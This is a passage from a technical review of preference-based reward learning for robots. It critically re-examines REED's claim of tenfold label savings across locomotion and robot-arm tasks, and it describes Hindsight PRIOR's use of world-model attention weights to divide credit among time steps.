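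Low prediction error is therefore no evidence of a good representation. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) illustrates this with LeWM, a world model for planning. Removing the term that keeps LeWM's representations varied cut its prediction error by more than four orders of magnitude, but its success rates on four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 56% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these rates come from only 50 episodes, but the drops are large.

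The contrastive loss directly rules out the constant solution, in which all vectors are the same, because the correct match then scores no higher than the other candidates. With 23 other candidates, the loss is $\ln 23 = 3.1$, and the network can lower it by distinguishing between states.

The distillation loss has no such term and relies on the stop-gradient, which *R2R2* (2026) still describes as critical for stable training. As a simplified example with squared error, suppose the representation is a single number, the prediction is 2 and the target is 3, so the error is 1. Halving the encoder's output halves both numbers and cuts the error to 0.25, although the prediction is no better. The stop-gradient treats the target as fixed at 3, so shrinking the prediction to 1 would raise the error to 4. Cosine similarity ignores length, but without a stop-gradient the network could still reduce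 the loss without predicting better, by turning all its vectors in the same direction.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a stop-gradient prevents collapse if the predictor also adapts fast enough. Their theorem covers a linear representation, given by a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per state and one column per feature. If the predictor is always optimal for the current features, then $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which records the columns' lengths and the angles between them, never changes.

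The best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the current features. The update to the features comes from those errors, so it can rotate the columns together but cannot shrink them or push them towards each other, which keeps initially different columns different. In simulations of 100 random environments, removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made the columns start to align.

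In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to predictors that take actions as input. They also trained nonlinear networks with 50 features on simulated robots. Without a stop-gradient, the features came to vary in far fewer than 50 independent directions, and the agents earned less reward. *TD-JEPA* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for predictions over longer periods, again assuming that the predictor adapts faster than the representation.

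These guarantees do not cover REED, whose encoders are nonlinear and learn at the same time as the predictor. The proofs also assume infinitely small updates, and Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse with updates of ordinary size. Metcalf and colleagues found that the distillation version often collapsed on robot-arm tasks.

### Which features the representation keeps

A representation that avoids collapse may still leave out features the user cares about. In the theory, which features it keeps depends on how predictable each one is. If a feature is always +1 or −1 and keeps its value with probability $p$ at each step, its expected next value is $\lambda = 2p - 1$ times its current value. This factor is called the feature's eigenvalue. It is 1 for a feature that never changes, 0 for one that changes at random, and −1 for one that flips at every step. A feature that flips at every step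 is just as predictable as one that never changes.

Tang and colleagues showed that self-prediction tends towards the features with the largest $\lambda^2$, though it can get stuck before reaching them. The proof assumes that every state is equally common and that each transition is as likely as its reverse. The second assumption doesn't hold for the Walker, because falling over is much easier than getting up.

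REED's predictor also uses the action. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case under even stricter assumptions and finds that the representation favours features whose $\lambda^2$ is large on average across actions. This average equals the square of the mean of $\lambda$ plus the variance of $\lambda$, so the representation also favours a feature more if different actions affect it differently.

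A thought experiment shows what this change does and does not fix. A robot has a gripper, and there is a lamp in the background. At each step, the robot either waits or operates the gripper, with equal probability. Waiting leaves the gripper unchanged with 95% probability, and operating it switches it between open and closed with 95% probability. The lamp switches on or off in 1% of steps, whatever the robot does. The user cares only about the gripper.

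| Feature | $\lambda$ when waiting | $\lambda$ when operating the gripper | Score if the predictor ignores actions | Score if it uses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper open or closed | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Lamp on or off | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Random flicker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the action, the gripper's next position is a 50/50 guess, so representing the gripper doesn't help self-prediction. Adding the action makes the gripper nearly as useful to represent as the lamp. But a representation with room for only one of the two would still encode the lamp, and no reward function computed from that representation could reward the right gripper position.

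*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) reports this kind of failure in an experiment with images of three dots. Networks trained to predict their own representations captured the stationary dot but missed the one that the actions controlled. One of them used a contrastive loss, which prevents collapse, so preventing collapse does not stop a network from favoring irrelevant features. A network that reconstructed the images captured both dots.

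Random noise causes less trouble than a predictable background. Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the states of simulated robots. Agents that predicted their own representations performed better than agents that predicted the complete next state, including the noise. On the four-legged Ant, however, every method performed poorly with 128 random numbers.

Keeping only the features that different actions affect differently discards any feature that all actions affect alike, and such features can matter a great deal. For example, a robot falls at the same speed whatever it does with its gripper, but a user still cares whether it falls. When Khetarpal and colleagues tried this method on small random environments, the error in estimating state values rose from about 6 to about 10,000.

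How well a network represents a feature can also depend on whether the feature helps predict others. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, gives the example of a traffic light, which may be hard to predict but helps predict whether the cars will stop. Levy's experiments confirm that a network can represent an unpredictable feature better when it helps predict others. A robot's representation could retain a slippery patch on the floor for the same reason.

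How far ahead the network predicts may matter too. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) trained networks to predict the results of moves among states whose input codes did not indicate which states were neighbours. The networks' internal representations reproduced the layout of the states only if training included long moves, and the length needed grew in proportion to the number of states. REED usually predicts a single step, which is less of a concern for the Walker, whose state already lists positions and velocities, than for camera images. Metcalf and colleagues predicted five steps ahead for the robot-arm tasks with images, where consecutive frames are very similar.

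### When these features are enough

Ni and colleagues identify two conditions that together make a representation sufficient for computing optimal values. It must predict the expected reward of each action and the distribution of the next representation. If two states have the same representation, then each action earns the same expected reward in both and leads to the same distribution of representations. The same is true at every later step, so the two states have the same optimal values.

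Predicting the next representation is not enough to learn the reward, because a constant representation can be predicted perfectly. REED has to learn to predict rewards from the labels. Its reward model does not need to predict the next representation, since it scores only the current step and the policy has its own networks. Next-state prediction therefore helps REED only if the resulting features happen to make the reward easier to identify from the labels.

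Khetarpal and colleagues give a reason to expect this. In their setting, every state has a random reward, and a linear function of the representation estimates the expected reward one step after each action. Under their assumptions, the features favoured by action-conditional self-prediction minimise the sum of the average error over all such rewards and a closely related error term. This setting resembles REED, whose final layer is linear apart from the tanh. But the guarantee is an average over all possible rewards, and a random reward is as likely to depend on the lamp as on the gripper, so a particular user's reward may be much harder to fit than the average one.

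In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) conclude that self-prediction works well when added to another learning task, whereas reconstructing the input can give better features when used alone. REED lies between these cases because it alternates between predicting states and fitting labels. Early in training, when there are few labels, the representation comes mostly from self-prediction.

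### The argument for needing fewer labels

The case that Metcalf and colleagues make for REED amounts to four claims:

1. People judge outcomes more than individual actions.
2. States and actions with similar outcomes deserve similar rewards.
3. Unlabelled transitions are plentiful.
4. Labels therefore only need to fit a simple function on a representation that the transitions have already shaped.

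The evidence that people care about outcomes is indirect. Metcalf and colleagues note that people find it hard to score a single state and action, and infer that people probably care about results. But people may find this hard because they need to watch a longer stretch of behaviour. If they judge by regret, they also consider consequences far beyond the next state. People can also care about how an action is done, such as how roughly a robot handles a cup. However, rough handling usually shows up in the next state, for example as a high speed, and summing rewards over a segment can capture a judgement about a longer stretch. REED's argument holds as long as the features people care about help to predict what happens next.

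Actions with similar outcomes sometimes need different rewards. Suppose a robot arm can push a red cup or a blue cup of the same shape and weight, and a push moves either one ten centimetres. The user wants the robot to touch only the red cup, because the blue one belongs to someone else. If the representation records only that a cup moved ten centimetres, the final layer must give both pushes the same reward.

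The outcomes of these two pushes are similar only in a description that leaves out which cup moved. If the state lists the position of each cup, the pushes lead to different next states, and a representation that merged them would predict badly. A cup's colour never changes, so it has an eigenvalue of 1, which under the theory is a reason to keep it too. The representation is more likely to merge the pushes when it is learned from camera images, because a cup's colour may affect only a few pixels. Labels can still separate the pushes by changing the encoder, but only if the teacher compares segments in which the robot touches different cups. Until then, a reward model that rewards one push is likely to reward the other.

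Transitions are plentiful and take none of the teacher's time. By the tenth round of questions, the Walker's buffer holds about 200,000. But they may be nearly identical, for example if the robot spends thousands of steps lying on the floor. Metcalf and colleagues report that redundant transitions can lead the network to overfit the prediction task. More data also does not help with the lamp in the background, because the network only learns to predict the lamp more accurately.

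There are two replies to the problem of the lamp. The first is that a large representation has room for both the lamp and the gripper. REED's has 256 numbers, while the Walker's state has only 18. However, REED's loss compares only five numbers per transition on the Walker, so the encoder can reach a low loss even if it discards everything that doesn't affect those five. The second reply is that labels can direct the encoder towards what matters. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) studied a linear model that infers actions from changes between observations. Changes unrelated to the actions ruined its results until the researchers supplied the true action for 1% of the data. This supports the idea that a few labels can redirect a representation, but a recorded action gives much more information than a preference, and the model trained on labelled and unlabelled data at the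 same time.

Whether a simple function is enough depends on how the representation is arranged. According to *Social-JEPA* (2026), accurate self-prediction determines a representation only up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. A linear final layer can undo this transformation by changing its weights, but a reward that is not linear in the features is harder to fit. If the user wants the Walker to move at exactly 1 metre per second, and the representation contains speed only as a single number, no linear function can peak at that speed. Training on the labels would then have to change the encoder, which next-state prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

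Even a linear function can need many labels. The final layer has 257 weights, and 50 binary answers cannot determine them all. So few labels are enough only if the representation varies mainly in a few directions and the reward depends on those. For example, if the Walker's representation varies mostly with forward speed, torso height and tilt, 50 comparisons may be enough to weigh them against one another. Most of the weights remain arbitrary if the representation varies equally in 200 directions, however well the network predicts the next state.

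## What the next-state-prediction experiments found

Metcalf and colleagues report that REED needs about a tenth as many labels as earlier methods. Their main evidence comes from five simulated tasks in which the reward model receives the robot's state as a list of numbers. Three are locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped), and two are Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target. Each method got between 50 and 2,000 labels on the locomotion tasks and between 2,500 and 20,000 on the arm tasks. All the labels came from six simulated teachers, and each score averages ten runs with different random seeds. In their 2022 workshop paper, Metcalf and colleagues listed a study with human teachers as a next step.

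A larger label budget meant more questions per round, with the same number of rounds. On the locomotion tasks, the teacher answered five questions in each of ten rounds with a budget of 50 labels, and fifty per round with a budget of 500. The last round came at roughly step 200,000 of 500,000 on Walker and Cheetah, and step 300,000 of a million on Quadruped. After that, the policy kept learning from a fixed reward model.

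The settings for the button task seem inconsistent. At 12 questions every 5,000 steps, using 2,500 labels takes more than 200 rounds, but a run of 500,000 steps allows only 100. Those runs may have used about half of their stated labels.

### The tenfold claim, task by task

According to the abstract, REED performs as well on the three locomotion tasks with 50 labels as existing approaches do with 500. PEBBLE is the most direct comparison, because REED is PEBBLE with next-state prediction and a slightly different reward network. The table gives the normalised return with the Oracle teacher and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

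| Task and method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PEBBLE | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.34 ± 0.11 | 0.52 ± 0.17 | 0.74 ± 0.18 |
| Walker, REED (distillation) | 0.66 ± 0.24 | 0.68 ± 0.23 | 0.74 ± 0.20 | 0.86 ± 0.20 |
| Walker, REED (contrastive) | 0.62 ± 0.22 | 0.78 ± 0.21 | 0.84 ± 0.20 | 0.90 ± 0.17 |
| Cheetah, PEBBLE | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.23 | 0.86 ± 0.14 |
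| Cheetah, REED (distillation) | 0.63 ± 0.23 | 0.69 ± 0.26 | 0.77 ± 0.28 | 0.88 ± 0.22 |
| Cheetah, REED (contrastive) | 0.70 ± 0.28 | 0.64 ± 0.28 | 0.73 ± 0.22 | 0.94 ± 0.21 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 0.38 ± 0.26 | 0.38 ± 0.21 | 0.54 ± 0.19 | 0.56 ± 0.21 |
| Quadruped, REED (distillation) | 0.65 ± 0.16 | 0.78 ± 0.16 | 0.90 ± 0.17 | 1.1 ± 0.21 |
| Quadruped, REED (contrastive) | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.18 | 0.95 ± 0.15 | 1.1 ± 0.21 |

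REED clearly helps when labels are scarce. With 50 labels, it triples PEBBLE's score on the Walker and roughly doubles it on the other two tasks. But a higher score with the same number of labels doesn't measure how many labels REED saves. The next table therefore gives, for all five tasks, the budget at which REED reaches the score that PEBBLE gets with more labels, interpolated linearly between the tested budgets.

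| Task | PEBBLE's labels and score | Labels REED needs for that score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 labels, 0.74 | About 90 (contrastive) or 200 (distillation) | 2.5 to 6 times |
| Cheetah | 500 labels, 0.86 | About 390 (contrastive) or 450 (distillation) | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| Quadruped | 500 labels, 0.56 | 50 or fewer | At least 10 times |
| Button press | 10,000 labels, 0.66 | Not reached with 20,000 (0.65) | None |
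| Sweep into | 10,000 labels, 0.28 | About 3,800 (contrastive) | 2.6 times |

So the tenfold saving in labels holds on one task out of five. The distillation version has no figures for the arm tasks because it collapsed on them. The contrastive version saves labels on the button task, but at a lower level of performance. It scores 0.49 with 2,500 labels, and PEBBLE scores 0.48 with 5,000.

These estimates are rough because scores vary between runs. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.06 for an average and about 0.09 for a difference between two averages, so differences below about 0.18 could easily be chance. On the Walker, REED with 50 labels scores 0.08 or 0.12 below PEBBLE with 500, so the data don't rule out a tenfold reduction in labels. On the Cheetah, the shortfall is 0.23 for the distillation version, which is hard to attribute to chance, and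 0.16 for the contrastive version, which is less clear. On the Quadruped, only the contrastive version is clearly ahead, but its score drops from 0.83 to 0.67 when the labels double from 50 to 100, so the 50-label score may be high by chance.

The ratio also depends on how much extra labels help PEBBLE. On the Quadruped, going from 50 labels to 500 raises PEBBLE's score by only 0.18, so any change to the algorithm that adds 0.18 at 50 labels counts as a tenfold reduction in labels. On the Cheetah, the same increase in labels adds 0.51. REED would have to add that much at 50 labels to reach the same ratio, but it adds 0.28 or 0.35.

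The savings on locomotion are modest when measured in human time. At three to five seconds per comparison, 500 labels take 25 to 42 minutes, and 100 labels take 5 to 8 minutes. A saving would matter most on the arm tasks, where 10,000 labels take 8 to 14 hours, but REED saves much less there.

### Averages and final policies

Because early progress raises the normalised return, REED could score higher than PEBBLE just by improving sooner. On the Cheetah, REED with 50 labels might also start slowly and still end level with PEBBLE with 500, in which case the table would understate how many labels REED saves.

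Metcalf and colleagues say their learning curves show both faster learning and better final performance. However, all their tables use the averaged score, and they give final returns only as plotted curves. The label savings estimated above are therefore based on average performance during training. Someone who cares only about how well the robot performs after training would need a table of final returns to know how many labels REED saves.

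### A misplaced score

The main table in the published conference paper contradicts the abstract. According to the abstract, REED with 50 labels on the Quadruped recovers 83% of the performance of training on the true reward. In the table, contrastive REED scores 0.31 ± 0.18, below PEBBLE, and Meta-Reward-Net scores 0.83 ± 0.12.

The appendix of the same paper lists 0.83 ± 0.12 for contrastive REED, which is the score that the main table lists for Meta-Reward-Net. The workshop paper, in which Metcalf and colleagues did not yet test Meta-Reward-Net, also lists 0.83 ± 0.12 for contrastive REED. The most likely explanation is that they swapped two cells in the main table when they added the rival methods. If so, Meta-Reward-Net actually scored 0.31 ± 0.18, but no other table confirms this.

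The swap also affects the averages in the table's last row. The printed averages over all ten conditions, 0.64 for contrastive REED and 0.57 for Meta-Reward-Net, match the printed cells. Undoing the swap changes them to 0.69 and 0.52, so the error made REED look worse than it was.

In another sign of careless copying, the appendix lists identical scores and standard deviations for the two versions of REED with all six teachers on the Walker with 1,000 labels, which could hardly happen by chance. The abstract also selectively reports the better version's result for each task, taking its 83% for the Quadruped from the contrastive version and its 66% for the Walker from the distillation version.

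### REED against SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net

Metcalf and colleagues also compared REED with three other extensions of PEBBLE. SURF adds pseudo-labels, RUNE explores where the reward is uncertain, and Meta-Reward-Net evaluates a reward by the values it produces. The table shows the contrastive version of REED because it works on all five tasks.

| Task and labels | PEBBLE | REED (contrastive) | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
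|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah, 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.44 | Probably 0.31 |
| Quadruped, 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Button press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
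| Button press, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Sweep into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

REED is the best method on locomotion with 50 labels. With 500 labels, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net match it on the Quadruped. SURF does about as well as REED on the arm tasks, with a slight lead in three of the four conditions.

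These results support the tenfold claim against some rivals. On the Cheetah, REED with 50 labels matches or beats SURF and RUNE with 500, although it doesn't match PEBBLE or Meta-Reward-Net. But SURF and RUNE do much worse there than plain PEBBLE, which is odd because both were designed to improve on it. Metcalf and colleagues used the settings from each rival's original paper but chose REED's learning rate, batch size and number of training passes separately for each task. Tuning the rivals in the same way might have narrowed the gap.

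REED could also work alongside SURF and RUNE, since SURF changes the labels, RUNE the exploration and REED the representation. Metcalf and colleagues also say the methods could be combined, but they report no experiment that does so.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

Metcalf and colleagues say that REED helps most when labels are scarce or wrong. They are right about scarce labels. We can check the claim about wrong labels by comparing how much the contrastive version adds to PEBBLE's score with each teacher, at the smallest budget for each task. The noisy teacher, their counterpart of Stoc, errs mostly on close pairs, while Mistake reverses a tenth of its answers.

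| Task and labels | Gain with Oracle | Gain with Mistake | Gain with the noisy teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 50 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Button press, 2,500 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Sweep into, 2,500 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

REED's gain is smaller with the Mistake teacher than with Oracle on all three locomotion tasks, which is the opposite of the claim. The button task fits the claim better, since PEBBLE drops from 0.37 with Oracle to 0.21 with Mistake, while REED drops only from 0.49 to 0.42. Results with the noisy teacher are mixed. On the Quadruped with 1,000 labels, PEBBLE reaches 0.48 and REED reaches 0.83 or 1.0, a larger gain than with Oracle.

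More labels don't make up for the Mistake labeller's errors on the Quadruped. Contrastive REED scores 0.49 with 50 of Mistake's labels and only 0.70 with 2,000, compared with 1.3 with 2,000 correct labels. This makes sense, because unlabelled transitions contain no information about which labels are wrong. A better representation can make it easier to see that one label conflicts with the others, but the reward model is still trained to fit the labels it gets.

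### Learning from images

In a second set of experiments, the reward model took camera images of 50 by 50 pixels as input instead of the robot's state. With these images, PEBBLE learned very little on locomotion, even with many labels. All the labels came from Oracle.

| Task and labels | PEBBLE | REED (distillation) | REED (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 50 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
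| Quadruped, 50 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Quadruped, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

REED with 50 labels beats PEBBLE with 1,000 on all three tasks, so by the measure used for the state-based tasks, it needs at most a twentieth as many labels. This comparison is less informative for the Walker and the Cheetah, because PEBBLE with 1,000 labels has barely learned anything on them. With 1,000 labels, REED learns a fairly good reward for the Walker from images and PEBBLE doesn't, but neither method learns the Cheetah.

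Metcalf and colleagues also tested six robot-arm tasks with image observations. On four of them (pressing a button and opening a drawer, a window or a door), both versions of REED with 5,000 labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with 20,000. REED therefore needed at most a quarter as many labels, a larger reduction than on the state-based arm tasks and one that matters more because the label budgets are so large. The other two tasks did not separate the methods. Closing a drawer was too easy, since PEBBLE scored 0.93 with only 2,500 labels, and sweeping was too hard for any method to score above 0.12.

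The distillation version never collapsed with images, although it often did with states on the arm tasks, possibly because the images in the buffer were less alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the states.

### A weaker base method

REED can also extend PrefPPO, the PPO-based version of the 2017 method. The results depend heavily on the task. With Oracle's labels on the Quadruped, PrefPPO scores 0.68 with 50 labels, and adding REED raises this to 0.90 or 1.2, depending on the version of REED. The contrastive version's score stays between 0.91 and 1.1 for every budget from 100 to 2,000 labels, so additional labels seem not to help.

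REED sometimes lowers scores on the Walker. With 200 labels, PrefPPO scores 0.93 alone and 0.78 or 0.81 with REED. The standard deviations are below 0.1, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Cheetah, REED raises or lowers scores by less than 0.1, and on the arm tasks PrefPPO scores below 0.25 with or without REED.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a lack of variety in the buffer. PPO learns slowly, so the agent keeps repeating similar behaviour, and next-state prediction has less to learn from. This would explain a small gain, but not why REED lowers the score on the Walker. They also suggest that the network overfits the prediction task when transitions are repetitive, which might explain the lower score.

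### Is it the dynamics?

REED differs from PEBBLE in three ways. Its network encodes states and actions separately, it trains on unlabelled data, and it uses that data to learn to predict the next state. Only the third difference concerns the dynamics. Metcalf and colleagues ran two experiments to rule out the other two as explanations for REED's performance.

The first control replaced next-state prediction with a training task that also uses unlabelled images but involves no dynamics. The network learned to produce the same representation for an image and a slightly altered copy, such as a different crop. This control ran only on the three image-based locomotion tasks. The table gives scores for the distillation version of both training tasks.

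| Task and labels | PEBBLE | With altered images | With next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Walker, 500 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Quadruped, 500 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Quadruped, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

On the Walker, altered images help a good deal with 1,000 labels but not at all with 50. Averaged over all five label counts, they account for about a third of REED's gain on the Walker and 60% on the Quadruped. So part of the benefit comes from giving the image encoder something to learn besides the labels, and the rest may come from learning the dynamics.

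This conclusion is tentative because the two tasks also differ in which layers they train. The task with altered images trains only the state encoder, whereas next-state prediction also trains the layers that combine the state with the action. A cleaner control would keep REED's whole network but train it on wrong next states, drawn at random from the buffer. Running such a control without images would also be useful, since the main results come from state-based tasks.

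The second experiment kept REED's network but removed the next-state prediction. This network has hardly any more weights than PEBBLE's (about 0.007% more for the Walker, according to Metcalf and colleagues), so the difference in size cannot matter much. Here are the scores with Oracle's labels.

| Task and labels | PEBBLE | REED's network alone | REED (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
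| Walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Quadruped, 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Button press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Button press, 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Button press, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Button press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweep into, 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Sweep into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
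| Sweep into, 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the new network makes no meaningful difference, performing about as well as PEBBLE or slightly worse. This is a fair summary of the locomotion results. On the Walker and the Quadruped, the network alone roughly matches PEBBLE, and nearly all of the gain appears only when next-state prediction is added.

It is wrong for the arm tasks. The network alone beats PEBBLE at seven of the eight budgets, and on the button task it beats the full method at all eight, counting both the Oracle scores and the averages over the six teachers. The differences between the network and the full method are mostly small compared with the spread between runs (0.58 ± 0.26 against 0.49 ± 0.25 with 2,500 labels), so we can't conclude that next-state prediction hurts performance. But it shows no sign of helping on the button task, and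 on sweeping the full method beats the network alone at only one budget with Oracle.

For the arm, encoding states and actions separately is enough to produce REED's modest advantage over PEBBLE with 2,500 labels. The 2.6-fold saving on sweeping may therefore have nothing to do with dynamics. Metcalf and colleagues don't explain why separate encoders help the arm but not the legged robots.

Neither control covers the most striking results. The network experiment left out the Cheetah and used no fewer than 250 labels, so it doesn't cover the runs with 50. The network seems unlikely to matter on the Walker with 50 labels when it didn't with 250, but nobody has shown that it doesn't. The arm tasks with images had neither control, so the fourfold reduction in labels there could come from the network, from extra training of the image encoder, or from learning the dynamics.

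### Steadier rewards

A policy has trouble learning from a reward that keeps changing. To test whether REED's reward changes less than PEBBLE's, Metcalf and colleagues measured how much the predicted reward for each transition in the buffer varied between updates of the reward model. They tested the distillation version of REED on the Walker and the Quadruped. Its predictions varied less than PEBBLE's when there were few labels, but the two were about equally steady with 500 or more.

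This fits the pattern in the scores, where REED's advantage on the Walker also shrinks as labels accumulate. Steadiness is weak evidence of quality, though, because a reward model that gave every transition the same reward would be perfectly steady and useless. Steadiness could also result from better rewards, if a model that starts out nearly right has less to correct.

### Using the reward again

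In a more informative test, Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy together as usual, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If REED's only advantage were smoother training, that advantage should disappear here, because the frozen reward doesn't change.

New policies trained with a frozen REED reward still did better than those trained with a frozen PEBBLE reward, so REED had learned a better reward function. Because a new policy has the finished reward from its first step, its results also depend less on how quickly the reward model improved during the original run.

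On the Walker, but not the other robot, new policies usually did slightly worse than policies trained along with the reward model, with both REED and PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that both reward models had overfitted the transitions they trained on. A new policy makes different mistakes while learning to walk, and the reward model may not have learned to score them.

On the Quadruped, new policies trained with a REED reward learned from more than 200 labels did better than the original policies. They also learned faster than policies trained on the true reward, which surprised the authors. This faster learning helps explain why REED's normalised returns on this task exceed 1. Policies can learn faster from a learned reward than from the true one if the learned reward gives more credit to steps that lead towards good walking, as Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2017. It is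 unclear whether next-state prediction encourages such a reward, since PEBBLE's returns also sometimes exceeded 1 on the Quadruped.

The new policies trained in the same simulator, with the same robot body and floor, so the test did not measure whether a dynamics-aware reward still works when the dynamics change, for instance when the robot carries a load. This limitation matters more for REED than for PEBBLE because REED's representation depends on what was predictable under the old dynamics.

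### After REED

REED's experiments should be easy to repeat, because Apple, where its authors worked, released the code, and each run needs only a simulator and one graphics card. Even so, independent evidence is scarce. *PB²* (2025) and Katkuri and colleagues' work on ranked images both cite REED but do not replicate its experiments. *PB²* studies exploration with a population of agents. Katkuri and colleagues compared ways of asking a vision-language model for labels, but did not examine how the reward network should learn from them.

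Other recent work has tried to reduce the number of labels needed by using prior knowledge. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) combines a learned reward with a rough one that the designer supplies, such as the negative distance between the robot's hand and the object. The paper adds this idea to SURF and Meta-Reward-Net and reports consistent improvements on arm tasks. For pressing a button, it used 2,000 labels with SURF and 100 with Meta-Reward-Net, both below the smallest number that Metcalf and colleagues tried. For sweeping, it used 5,000 labels, which is within the range tested for REED.

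The smallest budget Metcalf and colleagues tested on the same kind of task was 2,500 labels, 25 times as many as these 100. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable, because a designer who writes a reward based on distance has already specified much of what the robot should do. But they suggest testing the two methods together. A rough reward mostly describes the goal, and next-state prediction describes the effects of actions, so combining them might save more labels than either does alone.

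## Using a world model to divide credit among time steps

REED uses unlabelled transitions to shape the reward model's representation, but it learns how to divide a segment's reward among its steps from the labels alone. Hindsight PRIOR (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses the transitions for that division as well. It trains a world model to predict the next state, and trains the reward model to give a larger share of the segment's reward to the steps that matter most to that prediction.

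The argument for using a world model to divide credit starts from the idea that someone comparing two clips probably decides based on a few moments that sum up what happened. Verma and Metcalf assume that these moments are also the most useful for predicting what happens next.

### From attention weights to reward targets

The world model is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence by taking weighted averages over its positions. The weights, called attention weights, are positive, sum to 1 and depend on the input. Verma and Metcalf adapted the model from *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023), which was built for Atari games. The original also predicts rewards and is used to train a policy on simulated experience. Hindsight PRIOR drops both features and uses only the attention weights.

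The method adds these steps to PEBBLE:

1. During the initial exploration, an encoder learns to compress each state into 32 numbers, the latent state. The encoder then stays fixed.
2. Every 2,000 steps, the transformer trains on stored experience to predict the next latent state from the states and actions so far.
3. When the reward model is due for an update, the transformer processes each labelled segment. The attention weights behind its final prediction, averaged over the network's layers, give each step $t$ an importance $\alpha_t$.
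4. The reward model predicts a reward for every step. Their sum is the predicted return $\hat G$, and each step's target is its share, $\alpha_t \hat G$.
5. The reward model trains on the labels and the targets together:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2.$$

$L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $T$ is the segment length. The constant $\lambda$ brings the two terms to a similar scale. It is 5 on the Control Suite and 1,000 on Meta-World.

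Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in four steps, and the attention weights favour the grip.

| Step | Predicted reward | Importance | Target | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Grip | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| Lift | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The mean squared error is $0.66/4 = 0.165$. If the teacher prefers this segment to one whose rewards sum to 1.0 and already match their targets, the label loss is 0.31. With $\lambda = 5$, the combined loss is $0.31 + 5 \times 0.165 = 1.14$. Moving the four rewards to their targets reduces the second term to zero and keeps their sum at 2.0, so the predicted preference doesn't change. In this example, the extra loss only distinguishes between reward functions that fit the label equally well. Across many segments the two terms can conflict, because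 the reward model gives each state-action pair a single reward, while the pair's importance varies from segment to segment.

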